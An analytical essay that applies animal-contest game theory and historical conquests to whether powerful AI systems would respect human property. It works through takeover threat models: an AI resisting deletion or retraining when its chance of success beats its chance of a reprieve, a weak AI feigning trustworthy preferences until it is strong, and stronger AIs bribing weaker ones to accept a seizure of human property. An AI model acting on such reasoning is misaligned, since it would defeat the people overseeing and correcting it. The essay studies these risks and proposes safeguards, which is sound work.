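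The gain can be large. Over about ten years, chimpanzees at Ngogo, also in Uganda, killed around 20 members of neighbouring groups, and in 2009 they expanded their territory by 22%. In 2025 Brian Wood and his colleagues reported that females at Ngogo had 15 babies in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it, and that the chance of an infant dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. The study compares one group before and after the expansion, so other changes may have helped, but more food from a larger territory is a likely cause.

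Two neighbouring groups don't have to be very unequal for this to happen. A border may be safe when whole groups of chimpanzees meet there, but deadly for one chimpanzee feeding near it alone. Similarly, AI systems could be weaker than humanity as a whole but much stronger than a particular company or town. If the rest of humanity were slow to respond, the local gap in power would matter more than the overall one.

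The chimpanzees' borders also moved after one side became stronger in the area. The hawk-dove game allows this, because a change in strength changes how much an intruder can expect to lose by crossing.

### Promises made by an agent that is getting stronger

The balance of power between people and AI systems probably won't stay fixed for long. An AI that is weak today might sincerely offer to respect human property forever, and people might have good reason to accept. But it would still have to want to keep that promise once it became strong. Powell's finding that promises are fragile when power shifts quickly applies here.

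Suppose that people and an AI both want some land that will yield 100 units now and another 100 later. The AI would win a war 30% of the time if it fought now and 99% of the time if it waited. A war now would settle who gets both harvests, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units in any war. If they fight now:

- People expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- The AI expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50.

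If people don't fight now, they might keep the entire first harvest. But once the AI is strong, it can expect 99 − 10 = 89 from a war over the second harvest, so it will leave people with at most 11 units. Their total would be no more than 111, so they do better by attacking now.

As Fearon's argument suggests, both sides would prefer some deals to this war. People could take all of the first harvest and 40 units of the second, for a total of 140, leaving the AI with 60. The AI would gladly promise this today. But when the second harvest arrived, it would get 60 units if it kept its word and 89 if it fought, so people have no reason to believe the promise.

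This reason for an early war would disappear if the AI gained less power. If its chance of winning a later war were p, people could bargain for up to 110 − 100p units of the second harvest. They need at least 30 to match what they would expect from a war now, so waiting need not leave them worse off as long as p is no more than 80%.

Slower growth wouldn't necessarily protect what people own, though. As the AI's chance of winning a war rose from 50% to 80% and then to 99%, the most that people could keep of the harvest would fall from 60 units to 30 and then to 11. A border that left them with 60 units would hold until the AI's chance passed 50%, and after that they would have to keep redrawing it. If the AI's chance rose in many small steps, people might prefer each new concession to a war and lose nearly everything peacefully.

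The AI could compensate people in advance, but this works only if they consume what they receive before the AI becomes strong or turn it into something the AI can't take. In the example, people already take the whole first harvest, and the AI could seize anything they saved from it.

People could instead keep some means of hurting the AI after it had become strong. In the example, they would need to be able to do at least 29 units of extra damage in a later war, so that fighting would bring the AI no more than the 60 units it would get by keeping its promise. People would have to be willing to use this power, and it would have to remain effective as the AI improved. An AI that meant to break its promise would try to get rid of the threat first, so any attempt to weaken the threat would be a useful warning.

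The AI's preferences could have the same effect. If it disliked breaking the promise as much as it disliked losing 29 units, it would gain nothing by fighting, even if people were helpless. Developers have their best chance to instil such a preference while the AI is weak and they can still correct it. But a weak AI that planned to break its promise would have good reason to act as if it had the preference, so developers would need a way to check for the preference without relying on how the AI behaved while it was weak. They would also need to know that the preference would survive any changes the AI made to itself, and that its successors would share it.

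The AI might want to help people trust its promise. If they would otherwise attack now, it can expect only 50 units from the war, but 60 from a promise they believe. It would therefore gain by letting people inspect it, or by accepting changes that made betrayal impossible, even if it did not care about human welfare. This incentive lasts only while people could win a war and might start one. By the time the AI's chance of winning had reached 99%, it would have no such reason to make itself trustworthy.

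## How scarcity, desperation and repeated meetings change the outcome

An intruder with nowhere else to go may have a reason to attack an owner even if it isn't the stronger of the two. V and C are fixed numbers in the hawk-dove game, but in practice both depend on the intruder's prospects if it walks away. When those prospects change, two equally strong agents who have respected each other's property for years may start fighting.

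### The desperado effect

In 1987 Grafen argued that respect for ownership can destroy itself. He considered animals that can't breed without a territory, in a place where territories last a long time and rarely fall vacant. If everyone respects ownership, an animal that wins a territory will probably keep it, so V is large. An animal without one will probably never breed, so it has little to lose even by dying. As vacancies get rarer, C falls towards zero. Once C is below V, intruders do better to attack even when a territory has an owner. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

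Suppose that an owner can expect to raise 10 young, and that an intruder that retreats has a chance a of finding an empty territory. Retreating is then worth 10a young. Suppose also that the two are equally strong and that the loser of a fight dies. Compared with retreating, an intruder that wins gains V = 10 − 10a young, and one that loses is worse off by C = 10a.

| Chance of finding an empty territory | V | C | Better choice for the intruder |
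|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 | Attack |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | Retreat |

The loser dies in every row, but an intruder with good prospects loses more by dying. If only a fraction d of losers die and the rest keep searching, retreating is better only when a, the chance of finding an empty territory, is greater than 1/(1 + d). If half of losers die, for example, that chance must be above two-thirds for retreat to be better.

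A desperate intruder may attack even if it is weaker than the owner. When losing is fatal, it should attack whenever it is more likely to win than to find an empty territory. If only 10% of searches succeed, an intruder with a 20% chance of winning should attack. Grafen therefore thought that stronger owners would still have to fight for their territories, because showing their strength wouldn't be enough to keep intruders away.

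He extended the argument to any difference that leaves some individuals permanently on the losing side, which he called a divisive asymmetry. Adult size is an example, because the smallest animal would lose every contest under a rule that favoured the larger. Age is not divisive if the rule favours the old, because a young animal that gets itself killed gives up the years when others would have yielded to it. A rule that favoured the young would fail, since old animals would have nothing left to wait for.

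Grafen concluded that the Bourgeois rule can settle only contests that aren't very important to the animals. Maynard Smith's example was male lions, which use the rule to settle disputes over females in heat. Access to females is vital to a male lion, but each contest is over only one female.

Grafen and the other biologists who have studied scarcity and repeated meetings wrote about animals, so any lesson for AI is an inference unless someone has argued for it separately. Salib and Goldstein have argued that an AI has a reason to resist if it expects its makers to replace it. Grafen's reasoning suggests that even a small chance of success might be enough. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, with a 5% chance that they will change their minds. If failed resistance would also end in deletion, the AI would do better to resist whenever it thinks its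 chance of success is above 5%. The prospect of retraining could give it nearly the same incentive, because a version that no longer wanted paperclips wouldn't make them. An AI that cared only about finishing today's task would have much less reason to resist.

Developers could try to give an AI more to lose, for example by storing old systems instead of deleting them, or by letting AI systems own property that they would forfeit if they attacked. A promise of future property would work like the age rule, which young animals respect because they will benefit from it when they are older. But the AI would have to expect to last long enough to benefit, or care what happened to its successors. A system whose makers replace it every few months might not expect to last that long. These are also inferences, and nobody has tested them on AI systems with anything real at stake.

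### Fights to the death

In 1990 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar argued that animals should evolve to fight to the death when a large part of their lifetime's reproduction is at stake. Wingless male fig wasps are a standard example. In many species these males spend their whole lives inside the fig where they hatched, so they can mate only there. Science News Explores' *Fighting ‘like an animal’ may not be what you expect* treats a duel between stags as safer than one between these wasps.

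Male *Steinernema longicaudum* nematodes also readily kill each other. According to Science News' *Fighting like an animal doesn’t always mean a duel to the death*, a male coils his tail around his rival and squeezes until the rival's organs rupture. The same males also killed some females of another species, so competition for mates doesn't explain all their violence.

An animal may also be desperate because it is running out of time. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) describes a model by Mesterton-Gibbons in which each animal must own a site by the end of the season to reproduce. There are more sites than animals, but an animal searches at random and may keep finding occupied ones. Each time, it can fight or keep searching, but a predator may eat it before it finds an empty site. An animal that loses a serious fight is too badly injured to search again.

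If animals are unlikely to survive from one period to the next, the only stable strategy is to fight both as owner and as intruder. An animal may fight even when there are enough sites for everyone, because it is unlikely to live long enough to find a free one. If animals are likely to survive, a peaceful convention can last. That convention is the Bourgeois rule if owners have a large enough advantage in fights, and the reverse rule if their advantage is small.

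An AI might be in a similar position if it expected to be overtaken by a rival or shut down by its developers. Vast unclaimed resources in space wouldn't make such an AI more patient if it needed ten years to reach them and expected to survive for only one.

### Spiders in the desert and by the stream

*Agelenopsis aperta*, a desert spider of the American West, builds a flat web with a funnel where it hides. In dry grassland, food and shelter from the heat are scarce. Beside a permanent stream in Arizona, insects and good web sites are plentiful. Riechert (1993), in *Investigation of potential gene flow limitation of behavioral adaptation*, compared contests between owners and intruders of equal weight in five habitats. She recorded how often the owner escalated to potentially harmful behaviour after the two assessed each other.

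| Habitat | Food | Contests | Owners that escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert scrub | Scarcest | 34 | 79% |
| Desert grassland | Scarce | 23 | 77% |
| Dry stream bed | Scarce | 42 | 68% |
| Evergreen woodland | Scarce | 42 | 68% |
| Woodland by the permanent stream | Plentiful | 73 | 43% |

Only the spiders by the permanent stream differed clearly from the rest. The opponents weighed the same, so size can't explain this. Owners seem to fight harder where a lost web is difficult to replace.

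Ownership still mattered despite the scarcity. In 1988 Riechert and Peter Hammerstein calculated the stable strategy for the grassland spiders, measuring payoffs in the eggs a spider could expect to lay. In their model, the owner wins contests between spiders of similar weight, and otherwise the heavier spider wins. The grassland spiders behaved much as the model predicted. Grafen's conditions may not fully apply to them, since a spider that loses a good site might still lay some eggs at a worse one.

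The same analysis predicted that streamside spiders would never escalate, yet owners did so in 43% of contests. Riechert suspected that aggressive spiders were arriving from the drier evergreen woodland nearby. Using low metal fences with traps beside them, she found that 42% of the woodland spiders' movement was towards the stream, while only 3% of the streamside spiders' movement was towards the woodland.

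She then stocked eight enclosures by the stream with 76 young spiders each, from the same families. She covered four with netting to keep birds out and left the other four open. After six months, the open enclosures held an average of 11 spiders and the netted ones 19. In contests between spiders of equal weight, those from the netted enclosures won 74% of the time. Their offspring, which Riechert raised in the laboratory, won 12 of 14 contests against offspring from the open enclosures, although only one open enclosure had produced offspring. She concluded that birds had removed the bolder, more aggressive spiders, and that new arrivals normally kept replacing them.

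The streamside spiders were more aggressive than their surroundings justified because many had inherited a temperament suited to scarcity. An AI trained in competitive environments might similarly learn to grab resources and keep doing so when it had plenty. If so, giving it more wouldn't be enough to make it peaceful. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to look at the conditions in which an AI was trained as well as those in which it now works.

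### Somewhere else to go

Respecting owners can be a good strategy even for animals that don't defend what they have. In *Respect for property rights*, Morris and MacEachern (2013) simulated two kinds of animal choosing between a better habitat and a worse one. "Despots" challenged others for good territories and defended their own. "Pre-emptive" animals settled only on unoccupied land and surrendered it if a despot challenged them.

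Morris and MacEachern let a population of one kind grow for 1,000 generations and then introduced a single animal of the other kind. If it failed to establish itself within ten generations, they tried again with two, then four, then eight. They ran each simulation 99 times and varied the penalty for defending a territory from 0 to 0.5, while keeping the penalty for searching and challenging at 0.02.

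The two kinds often coexisted, and the pre-emptive one did better overall. Its advantage grew when it was there first and when defence was demanding. Morris and MacEachern concluded that real populations probably contain both kinds, and that respect for property may often prevail over open conflict.

This supports the hope that a powerful agent will lose less by settling unoccupied land than by fighting over somebody else's. It is less encouraging for the people the agent might challenge, because they would have nowhere else to go if they gave up the Earth. Pre-emptive animals prosper despite surrendering their territory because they can look for another.

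If an AI can get resources elsewhere, V is only the difference in value between our resources and the next best ones. If the Earth's metals were worth 20 to it and an asteroid's were worth 17 after the extra delay and transport, V would be 3, and an expected loss of 5 from fighting would deter it. If other AI systems had already claimed the asteroids, V would rise to 20 and the same loss would no longer deter it, even though neither the AI nor the people had become stronger or weaker.

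### Wants that level off

V also depends on how much an agent still wants. Suppose an AI holds 1,000 units of resources and could fight an equally strong owner. It would end up with 1,500 units if it won and 600 if it lost. The table below shows V and C for three AI systems with different wants. Each row uses its own scale, so V and C can be compared only within a row.

| What the AI wants | V | C | Better choice |
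|---|---|---|---|
| More, with every unit worth the same | 500 | 400 | Attack |
| More, with every doubling worth the same | 0.41 | 0.51 | Hold back |
| 1,000 units and no more | 0 | 400 | Hold back |

The middle row uses the natural logarithm of what the AI holds, a common way to represent wants that taper off. Such an AI values the 500 units it might gain less than the 400 it might lose. But tapering wants are weak protection against a strong AI. The AI in the first row should attack if its chance of winning is above 44%, and the one in the middle row if its chance is above 56%, so both should attack people who would almost certainly lose. Only the AI with a fixed limit has no reason to attack, whatever its chance of winning.

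Even that AI is safe only once it has enough. Suppose it has 600 units and needs 1,000 for a project that is worthless unless finished. It loses nothing by risking the 600, so C is zero and it becomes a desperado. A satisfied AI might also want a larger reserve in case someone later tried to take what it had. An AI with modest wants would be easiest to live with if people let it satisfy those wants early and it felt secure afterwards. These conclusions come from the hawk-dove game, not from evidence about what real AI systems want.

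### Neighbours and strangers

Animals that meet repeatedly often fight less. Territory holders, for example, are often less aggressive towards familiar neighbours than towards strangers, which biologists call the dear-enemy effect. Werba, Stuckert and colleagues (2022), in *Stranger danger*, analysed 138 studies of 105 species in eight taxonomic classes and found that the effect was common. It varied with the class of animal and whether the owner was breeding, and how researchers measured aggression affected their chances of finding it. Werba and colleagues couldn't determine which of several competing explanations was right.

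*Dear enemies or nasty neighbors* (Christensen and Radford, 2018) gives the most common explanation, that neighbours are usually less of a threat than strangers. They turn up at a known border and already have territories, while a stranger may be looking for one to take. When a group of green woodhoopoes, an African bird, wins a conflict with its neighbours, it feeds on their land for a while and then goes home, but groups have permanently lost their territories to strangers.

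Repeated meetings also give neighbours something to lose by cheating. Suppose a bird could take a strip of land worth 4 from its neighbour, but would then lose 1 in every later season because the neighbour became hostile. If the chance of another season together is always w, they can expect w/(1 − w) more seasons. With w at 90%, that is nine seasons, so the bird would lose 9 to gain 4 and should leave the strip alone. With w at 75%, it is three seasons, so the bird would lose only 3 and should take the land.

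Territory owners seem to become less tolerant of neighbours who cheat. When researchers repeatedly put a neighbour's droppings in European rabbits' territories, the rabbits responded more and more strongly. Christensen and Radford cite similar results in fish and birds, including song sparrows that distinguish between more and less aggressive neighbours.

In some species, including banded mongooses, chimpanzees and several social insects, the effect is reversed, and owners react more strongly to neighbours than to strangers. Neighbouring groups of banded mongooses may take over a territory and kill its holders, while strangers usually arrive in small groups that the residents outnumber. Orange-crowned warblers react more strongly to neighbours where many breed close together, but more strongly to strangers where the population is less dense. Male song sparrows tolerate neighbours better than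 strangers only while their mates aren't fertile.

The University of Iceland's *Can mink be friendly* reports on a review of 63 studies of 48 mammal species. Several of these species tolerate neighbours better than strangers in some circumstances and strangers better in others. Menja von Schmalensee, who led the research, thinks the animals are adjusting to the threat and not simply getting used to each other. Her team also tracked 66 American mink, which have a reputation for attacking their own kind. The team saw unrelated mink together 50 times, and encounters between neighbours were more likely to be friendly or neutral than those involving a stranger.

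Tolerating neighbours may bring less benefit than biologists expected. In *No reproductive fitness benefits of dear enemy behaviour in a territorial songbird*, Reichert, Crane and colleagues played songs to male great tits to imitate a new neighbour. They found no sign that birds showing this tolerance bred more successfully.

If the threat explanation is right, living beside an AI for years wouldn't in itself make people safe. An AI with its own land and steady needs might behave like a neighbouring woodhoopoe group, but one that needed twice as much land every year would be more like a neighbouring troop of chimpanzees, however familiar it had become. A rabbit can also recognise the neighbour that keeps trespassing, whereas people who caught one of a million identical copies of an AI trespassing might not know whether to stop trusting the others. These comparisons are inferences too.

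### Turning theft into trade

People can sometimes learn to respect property that nothing protects. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* describes laboratory economies in which people could specialise and trade, but could also take each other's goods without penalty. Under the hawk-dove model, they would have little reason to hold back, because C, the harm from fighting, is zero.

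In five of the six sessions, the participants developed a convention of "mutual taking". In the simplest case, one person makes bread, another makes cheese, and each lets the other take some instead of handing it over. Taking that would otherwise have been theft becomes half of a trade, and this kind of trade crowded out ordinary theft.

The researchers had tried to predict the outcome with simple software agents, which returned good or bad treatment in kind and gradually shifted towards whatever earned them more. The agents matched people's behaviour when property was protected from the start. They didn't match it without protection, because the people invented a convention, mutual taking, that the agents didn't have. When the researchers gave the agents that option, the agents adopted it and matched the people again.

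This supports Salib and Goldstein's hope that trade can keep the peace between people and AI systems, and it suggests that someone may have to supply the convention first. The agents were far simpler than today's AI models, which might well think of mutual taking themselves. But every agent in these economies could make something that others wanted, and an AI that could make everything it needed wouldn't need to trade with people.

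## Whether third parties would defend the weak

People can't rely on trade once they have nothing an AI wants, or on retaliation once they can't hurt it. If they have neither protection, they need third-party enforcement, in which other agents punish an AI that violates their boundaries.

Punishment by others works like the damage, D, that an owner can do in a fight. With V = 4, C = 10 and an intruder that wins 99% of the time, an attack is worth 3.86 to the intruder if it suffers no extra damage. The owner is safe if the intruder expects to lose more than that to punishment by other agents. Suppose others notice 80% of attacks and punish half of those. The intruder is then punished 40% of the time, so each punishment has to take more than 9.65 from it. If others notice only 10% of attacks, each punishment has to take more than 77.

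An owner's weakness hardly matters if third parties are strong enough to punish the intruder and have a reason to do so.

### Owners who scream

In 1991, Hans Kummer and Marina Cords published experiments in which a low-ranking long-tailed macaque had a food container that a higher-ranking one could try to take. According to a summary by Kanngiesser and colleagues, dominant monkeys respected possession of movable containers but not of fixed ones.

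Brosnan reports that if the string extended beyond the owner's immediate surroundings, the more dominant monkey typically took control of the object, even though the owner was holding it. An owner who was merely close to the food had no protection.

Kummer and Cords thought that monkeys respected ownership partly because other monkeys might help the owner. Rivals were more likely to challenge older owners, who are less likely to scream and so attract less help. The string may fit this explanation too, since a rival that can pull the food away from a distance might avoid a noisy struggle. But an owner can also run off with a movable container, as Kanngiesser and colleagues point out. Older monkeys may also be easier to rob for other reasons. A better test would compare the same owners with and without potential helpers nearby.

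*The emergence of human prosociality* reports that a low-ranking chimpanzee screams loudly enough when robbed to get the group's attention, and the group may chase or threaten the thief. The same review denies that dominant primates are following a norm of ownership when they leave a subordinate's food alone. For people who wanted protection from an AI, it would make little difference whether the AI respected their rights or only feared that others would intervene.

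Third parties may not defend the weak, however. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012), chimpanzees could punish a thief by collapsing the tray that held the stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees did so when their own food was stolen, but not when another chimpanzee's was, even if the victim was a relative.

Other animals sometimes intervene. Brosnan cites observations of ravens attacking birds that steal from another raven. *Human and nonhuman norms* mentions reports of "policing" in chimpanzees and pigtailed macaques, in which an animal breaks up a fight without taking sides. Policing differs from defending property, because a bystander who only wants quiet will be satisfied once the fighting stops, whoever ends up with the food.

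### What an enforcer needs

An observer has to know about a theft before it can punish the thief. Brosnan suggests that animals rarely defend absent owners because they can't tell each other about thefts nobody else saw. AI systems wouldn't have this problem, since they could share records of what happened. But they might still miss a theft that looked like an ordinary sale, or one that left no human alive to report it.

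The observer must also see the theft as breaking a rule that protects the observer too. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, tested whether people think this way. In their first experiment, 119 people each played two roles. As "dictator", each divided $10 with a stranger. As observer, each had $5 and could spend it to punish a dictator, and every dollar spent removed 20% of what the dictator had kept. Everyone was anonymous and played only once, so observers could not gain money by punishing.

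Many observers punished anyway. When the dictator kept everything, 55% of them spent at least a dollar on punishment and 15% spent all five. Observers also guessed how much the dictator would give up to benefit them. They expected someone who had been mean to a stranger to be equally mean to them, and the worse they expected to be treated, the more they punished. Their guesses were sensible, because dictators who gave strangers less did value the observers less.

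In a second experiment, conducted online with 395 people, some observers learned how the dictator had treated both them and somebody else. These observers based their decisions to punish on their own treatment. Krasnow and colleagues conclude that people punish on behalf of strangers because, in the small groups where humans evolved, anyone who cheated your neighbour might well cheat you next.

A follow-up study, *The psychology of deterrence explains why group membership matters for third-party punishment* (2017), varied whether the players belonged to the same group. People punished wrongdoers from another group more harshly than wrongdoers from their own. They punished most when they expected to be treated worst themselves. If AI systems reacted the same way, they would more readily punish a rival AI than one of their own kind for robbing people.

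Finally, punishing the thief has to be better for the observer than ignoring the theft. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see someone who punishes on another's behalf as both formidable and likeable, even if the attempt fails. But they expect punishing to be safest for dominant individuals, because the target will probably back down and is less likely to retaliate. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that the weaker AI systems would protect people, because the systems that might sympathize most with the victims would also take the greatest risk by speaking up for them.

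Punishment can also work against the original owner. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and, according to *Human and nonhuman norms*, destroy the whole nest if the host rejects the egg. AI systems that agreed to share out human property could likewise punish any AI that refused to go along.

### Would AI systems expect to be next?

Assadi's case assumes that AI systems would reason much as Krasnow's observers did and conclude that an AI that robs people might later rob other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, using their example of the farmer and the hen's eggs, that AI systems would put people in a separate category and so learn nothing from how other AI systems treated people.

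In Krasnow's experiments, people drew conclusions about their own safety from how someone treated a stranger, which gives Assadi some support. But they relied on this evidence much less once they knew how that person treated them. AI systems that could inspect each other well enough to see who planned to rob whom would be like these better-informed observers, so they would learn little about their own safety from how another system treated humans.

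People also punish in experiments where they have nothing to gain, because they carry over a habit from situations where punishing was useful. An AI might instead calculate whether punishing is useful in each case. In his December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts for agents who can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out would have less need for a rule broad enough to cover humans.

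In Assadi's AXRP interview, Filan applied the argument to people. He said that if agents who expect something stronger to come along have reason to protect the weak, then people who expect powerful AI should stop killing pigs, to set a better precedent. Yet he thought that vegetarians were a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi answered that most people have never considered that something stronger might come along, whereas AI systems will all know that more capable ones are coming. He added that animals don't follow the rule, since pigs and cattle sometimes kill people. He also said he might think about becoming vegetarian again.

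His first answer explains why most people eat pork, but not why people who have heard the argument still eat it. They may doubt that a future AI would treat them better because they had spared pigs. An AI could likewise doubt that sparing people would lead to better treatment for itself.

Guive Assadi's essay draws on Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines about keeping silent when "they" came for other groups. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and didn't object to discrimination against Jews. According to Assadi, he became a dissident only when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a lesson in why nobody should violate other people's rights. It is a good lesson, but Niemöller learned it only after the regime had gone further than he had trusted it to go. An AI that took as long to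 object would not help the first victims.

Assadi expects alliances that include both humans and AI systems, or rival alliances of AI systems once people no longer matter, rather than a conflict between humans and AI systems. He compares the danger of denying AI systems any rights to that of slave revolts. In 1804, for example, after Haiti's revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. This is a reasonable argument for treating AI systems decently, but it doesn't explain why AI systems that already had their rights would defend ours.

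### When the weakest AI would object

A simple model shows how much depends on where AI systems expect the line to fall. It uses Assadi's three grades of AI, from A (least capable) to C (most capable). The C systems propose to seize everything people own, and the A systems must decide whether to object, for example by going on strike.

Let W be an A system's wealth, and let q be the extra chance of losing that wealth later because the seizure set a precedent. If the A system keeps quiet, it gets a share, g, of what people owned. If it objects, it loses that share and also loses k in wages and retaliation, but it has a chance, s, of stopping the seizure. Keeping quiet is worth g − qW on average, and objecting is worth −k − (1 − s)qW. It should therefore object if

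sqW > g + k.

Suppose that W is 100 and that g and k are both 5. The right-hand side is then 10.

| What the A systems expect | q | s | sqW | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans will ever lose their property | 2% | 50% | 1 | Keep quiet |
| Anyone who stops being useful will lose it | 60% | 50% | 30 | Object |
| The same, but the C systems hardly need A systems any more | 60% | 10% | 6 | Keep quiet |

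Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the first row, and Assadi expects something like the second. The third row is a problem for Assadi even if he is right about how AI systems would think. As the A systems become obsolete, they have more reason to fear the precedent, but a strike by them would do less harm to the C systems. The A systems would therefore have to object on behalf of people whose work no longer matters before their own work stops mattering too.

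The B systems might be better protectors. Suppose they have a 30% chance of being robbed later and an 80% chance of stopping the seizure, because the C systems still depend on them. Their sqW is then 24, so they should object. But the C systems could offer each of them a larger share of the proceeds. With k still at 5, a share above 19 would keep a B system from objecting. This would be easiest in the early years, when people still owned nearly everything and there was more to share out.

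The C systems could also promise that nobody except humans would ever lose their property. They would lose nothing by promising this if the others believed them. The others might not, because they would have just watched the C systems break the law, and Assadi expects AI systems to keep having trouble making binding promises. If AI systems solved that problem, they could run a very reliable system of property rights for themselves and would have much less reason to include us.

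A strike also needs many participants. If the A systems were a thousand separate agents, each might add only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. In the second row, joining would then be worth 0.03 to each of them, and each would prefer to leave the strike to the others. A thousand copies of one system might avoid this problem, because each would know that the rest were reasoning the same way.

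Third parties who don't care about property rules may still oppose a seizure because they don't want the robber to become stronger. Millidge thinks AI systems could police defectors if the systems were roughly equal in power. He distinguishes an agent that is more powerful than anybody else from one that is more powerful than everybody else combined. Suppose one AI has 30% of all military power and seven others have 10% each. It could beat any one of them, but not all seven together, and they might join forces to stop it from taking the Earth.

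Outside help for the weak can disappear if the strong agree to divide what the weak have. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each had reason to worry about the others gaining territory in Poland. They settled the matter by dividing the country among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, until no Polish state was left.

### What conquerors left behind

Those who expect AI systems to rob people point to past conquests in which technologically advanced societies took everything from weaker ones. Assadi replies that conquerors rarely took everything, and that those who did had usually never shared a legal system with the people they conquered.

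Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of total expropriation that made sense for the conquerors. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population lost many technologies over time. The British arrived around 1800 and, in his account, found no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many Tasmanians in a short war and moved the survivors to a smaller island, where they gradually died out.

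Part of this account is wrong. The fighting lasted for several years in the 1820s and early 1830s, and the Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists. The government did negotiate, through its agent George Augustus Robinson, who travelled among the surviving groups from 1830 and persuaded most of them to leave for Flinders Island. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they went because of promises the government then broke. In 1846 some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement and had not been taken prisoner. The Tasmanians did not die out. Thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today, many descended from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

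The corrections make Tasmania a more worrying precedent for people facing AI. Colonists and Aboriginal people could talk to each other, Aboriginal people could do some damage, and on paper both groups shared a legal system. Around 1830 Governor George Arthur had boards painted to show that he would hang anyone who committed murder, whether colonist or Aboriginal. But the colony's courts never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. Nearly all the witnesses, jurors and officials came from the group that wanted the land, and the British government, which might have restrained them, was months away by ship.

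The Cherokee had a much stronger legal claim. Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy towards them with Andrew Jackson's. Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up intensive farming, which would let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee adopted the new methods and a system of government like that of the United States, but Jackson then abandoned the deal and had them removed. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and the wars that followed were expensive.

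The two presidents differed less than this suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Native American claims to land within the state. Even the policy Assadi prefers would have taken about nine-tenths of the land.

The Cherokee also had the kind of outside support that people might hope for from friendly AI systems. Missionaries and many northern politicians took their side, and the law authorising removal passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson didn't enforce it. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee west, and by a common estimate around 4,000 died.

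Assadi may be right that removal was bad for the United States as a whole. But the settlers who got the land were not the soldiers who later fought in the West, so the nation's damaged reputation gave the settlers little reason to stop. An AI would likewise have little reason to stop if it expected to keep most of what it took while all AI systems shared the harm to the property system.

Indigenous peoples lost nearly all their land in what is now the United States. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Justin Farrell and colleagues, 2021) compared the historical and present lands of hundreds of tribes and found that the total area had fallen by almost 99%. About 42% of the tribes had no recognised land left, and the rest held an average of 2.6% of their former area. Assadi concedes that this dispossession was more thorough than most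 conquests in Europe and Asia, though he thinks writers often exaggerate how much conquerors took.

India fits his argument better. More than 500 princely states, covering about two-fifths of the subcontinent, survived under British rule, and some royal families kept their lands throughout. But Britain annexed several other states in the 1840s and 1850s, including Awadh, one of the richest. Resentment over the annexations contributed to the rebellion of 1857, though some princes, including the ruler of Hyderabad, stayed on Britain's side. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and take no more territory.

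The British let the princes keep their states because the princes were useful and because seizing everything had proved dangerous. Law formalized the arrangement, but the British had broken treaties with princes before. A conqueror can also leave most property in place while its owners remain vulnerable to terrible harm. Ordinary Indians kept a good deal of property, but they paid taxes on it to a government they couldn't remove, and millions of them starved in the famine of 1876 to 1878 while merchants went on exporting grain.

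Hyderabad lost its protection when the British left. It tried to remain independent and took its case to the United Nations Security Council, but in September 1948 the Indian army took control within a week.

Usefulness explains most of Assadi's other examples. He says the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility because it was easier to rule Mexico through people whom everyone already obeyed. The city of Tlaxcala, which had fought alongside the Spanish, kept some of its lands. Assadi also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn their fields into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and to tax them instead.

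Yelü Chucai's advice was good because Chinese farmers produced more than pasture would have. He would have had a harder time making a case for people who produced nothing, whom Assadi's proposal is also meant to protect.

### Borders since 1945

The best evidence that third parties can protect the weak comes from relations between countries. Many small states survive beside larger neighbours they could not defeat. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), Mark Zacher found that territory changed hands after roughly 80% of territorial wars before 1945, but only about 30% of later ones. He attributed this to a growing norm against altering borders by force, and found no major case of successful territorial aggression after 1976.

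In Kuwait, the norm worked as its supporters would want. Iraq conquered the country in two days in August 1990 and declared it an Iraqi province. Within seven months, a US-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out. Everyone had noticed the invasion, governments with weak neighbours or weak armies saw that the norm protected them too, and the coalition was so much stronger than Iraq that it could enforce the norm with fairly little difficulty. Kuwait also had a great deal of oil, which other countries did not want Iraq to control.

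In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020), Dan Altman used more complete data and found that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, countries often started a war and then occupied large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it, increasingly choosing places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that countries avoid aggression likely to start a war more than they avoid taking territory as such.

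A norm of this kind among AI systems might stop one of them from seizing a country but not from taking one uninhabited stretch of seabed after another. Each loss would be too small for the others to fight over. People would have the most trouble getting help to protect things they share but nobody guards, such as the oceans and the air.

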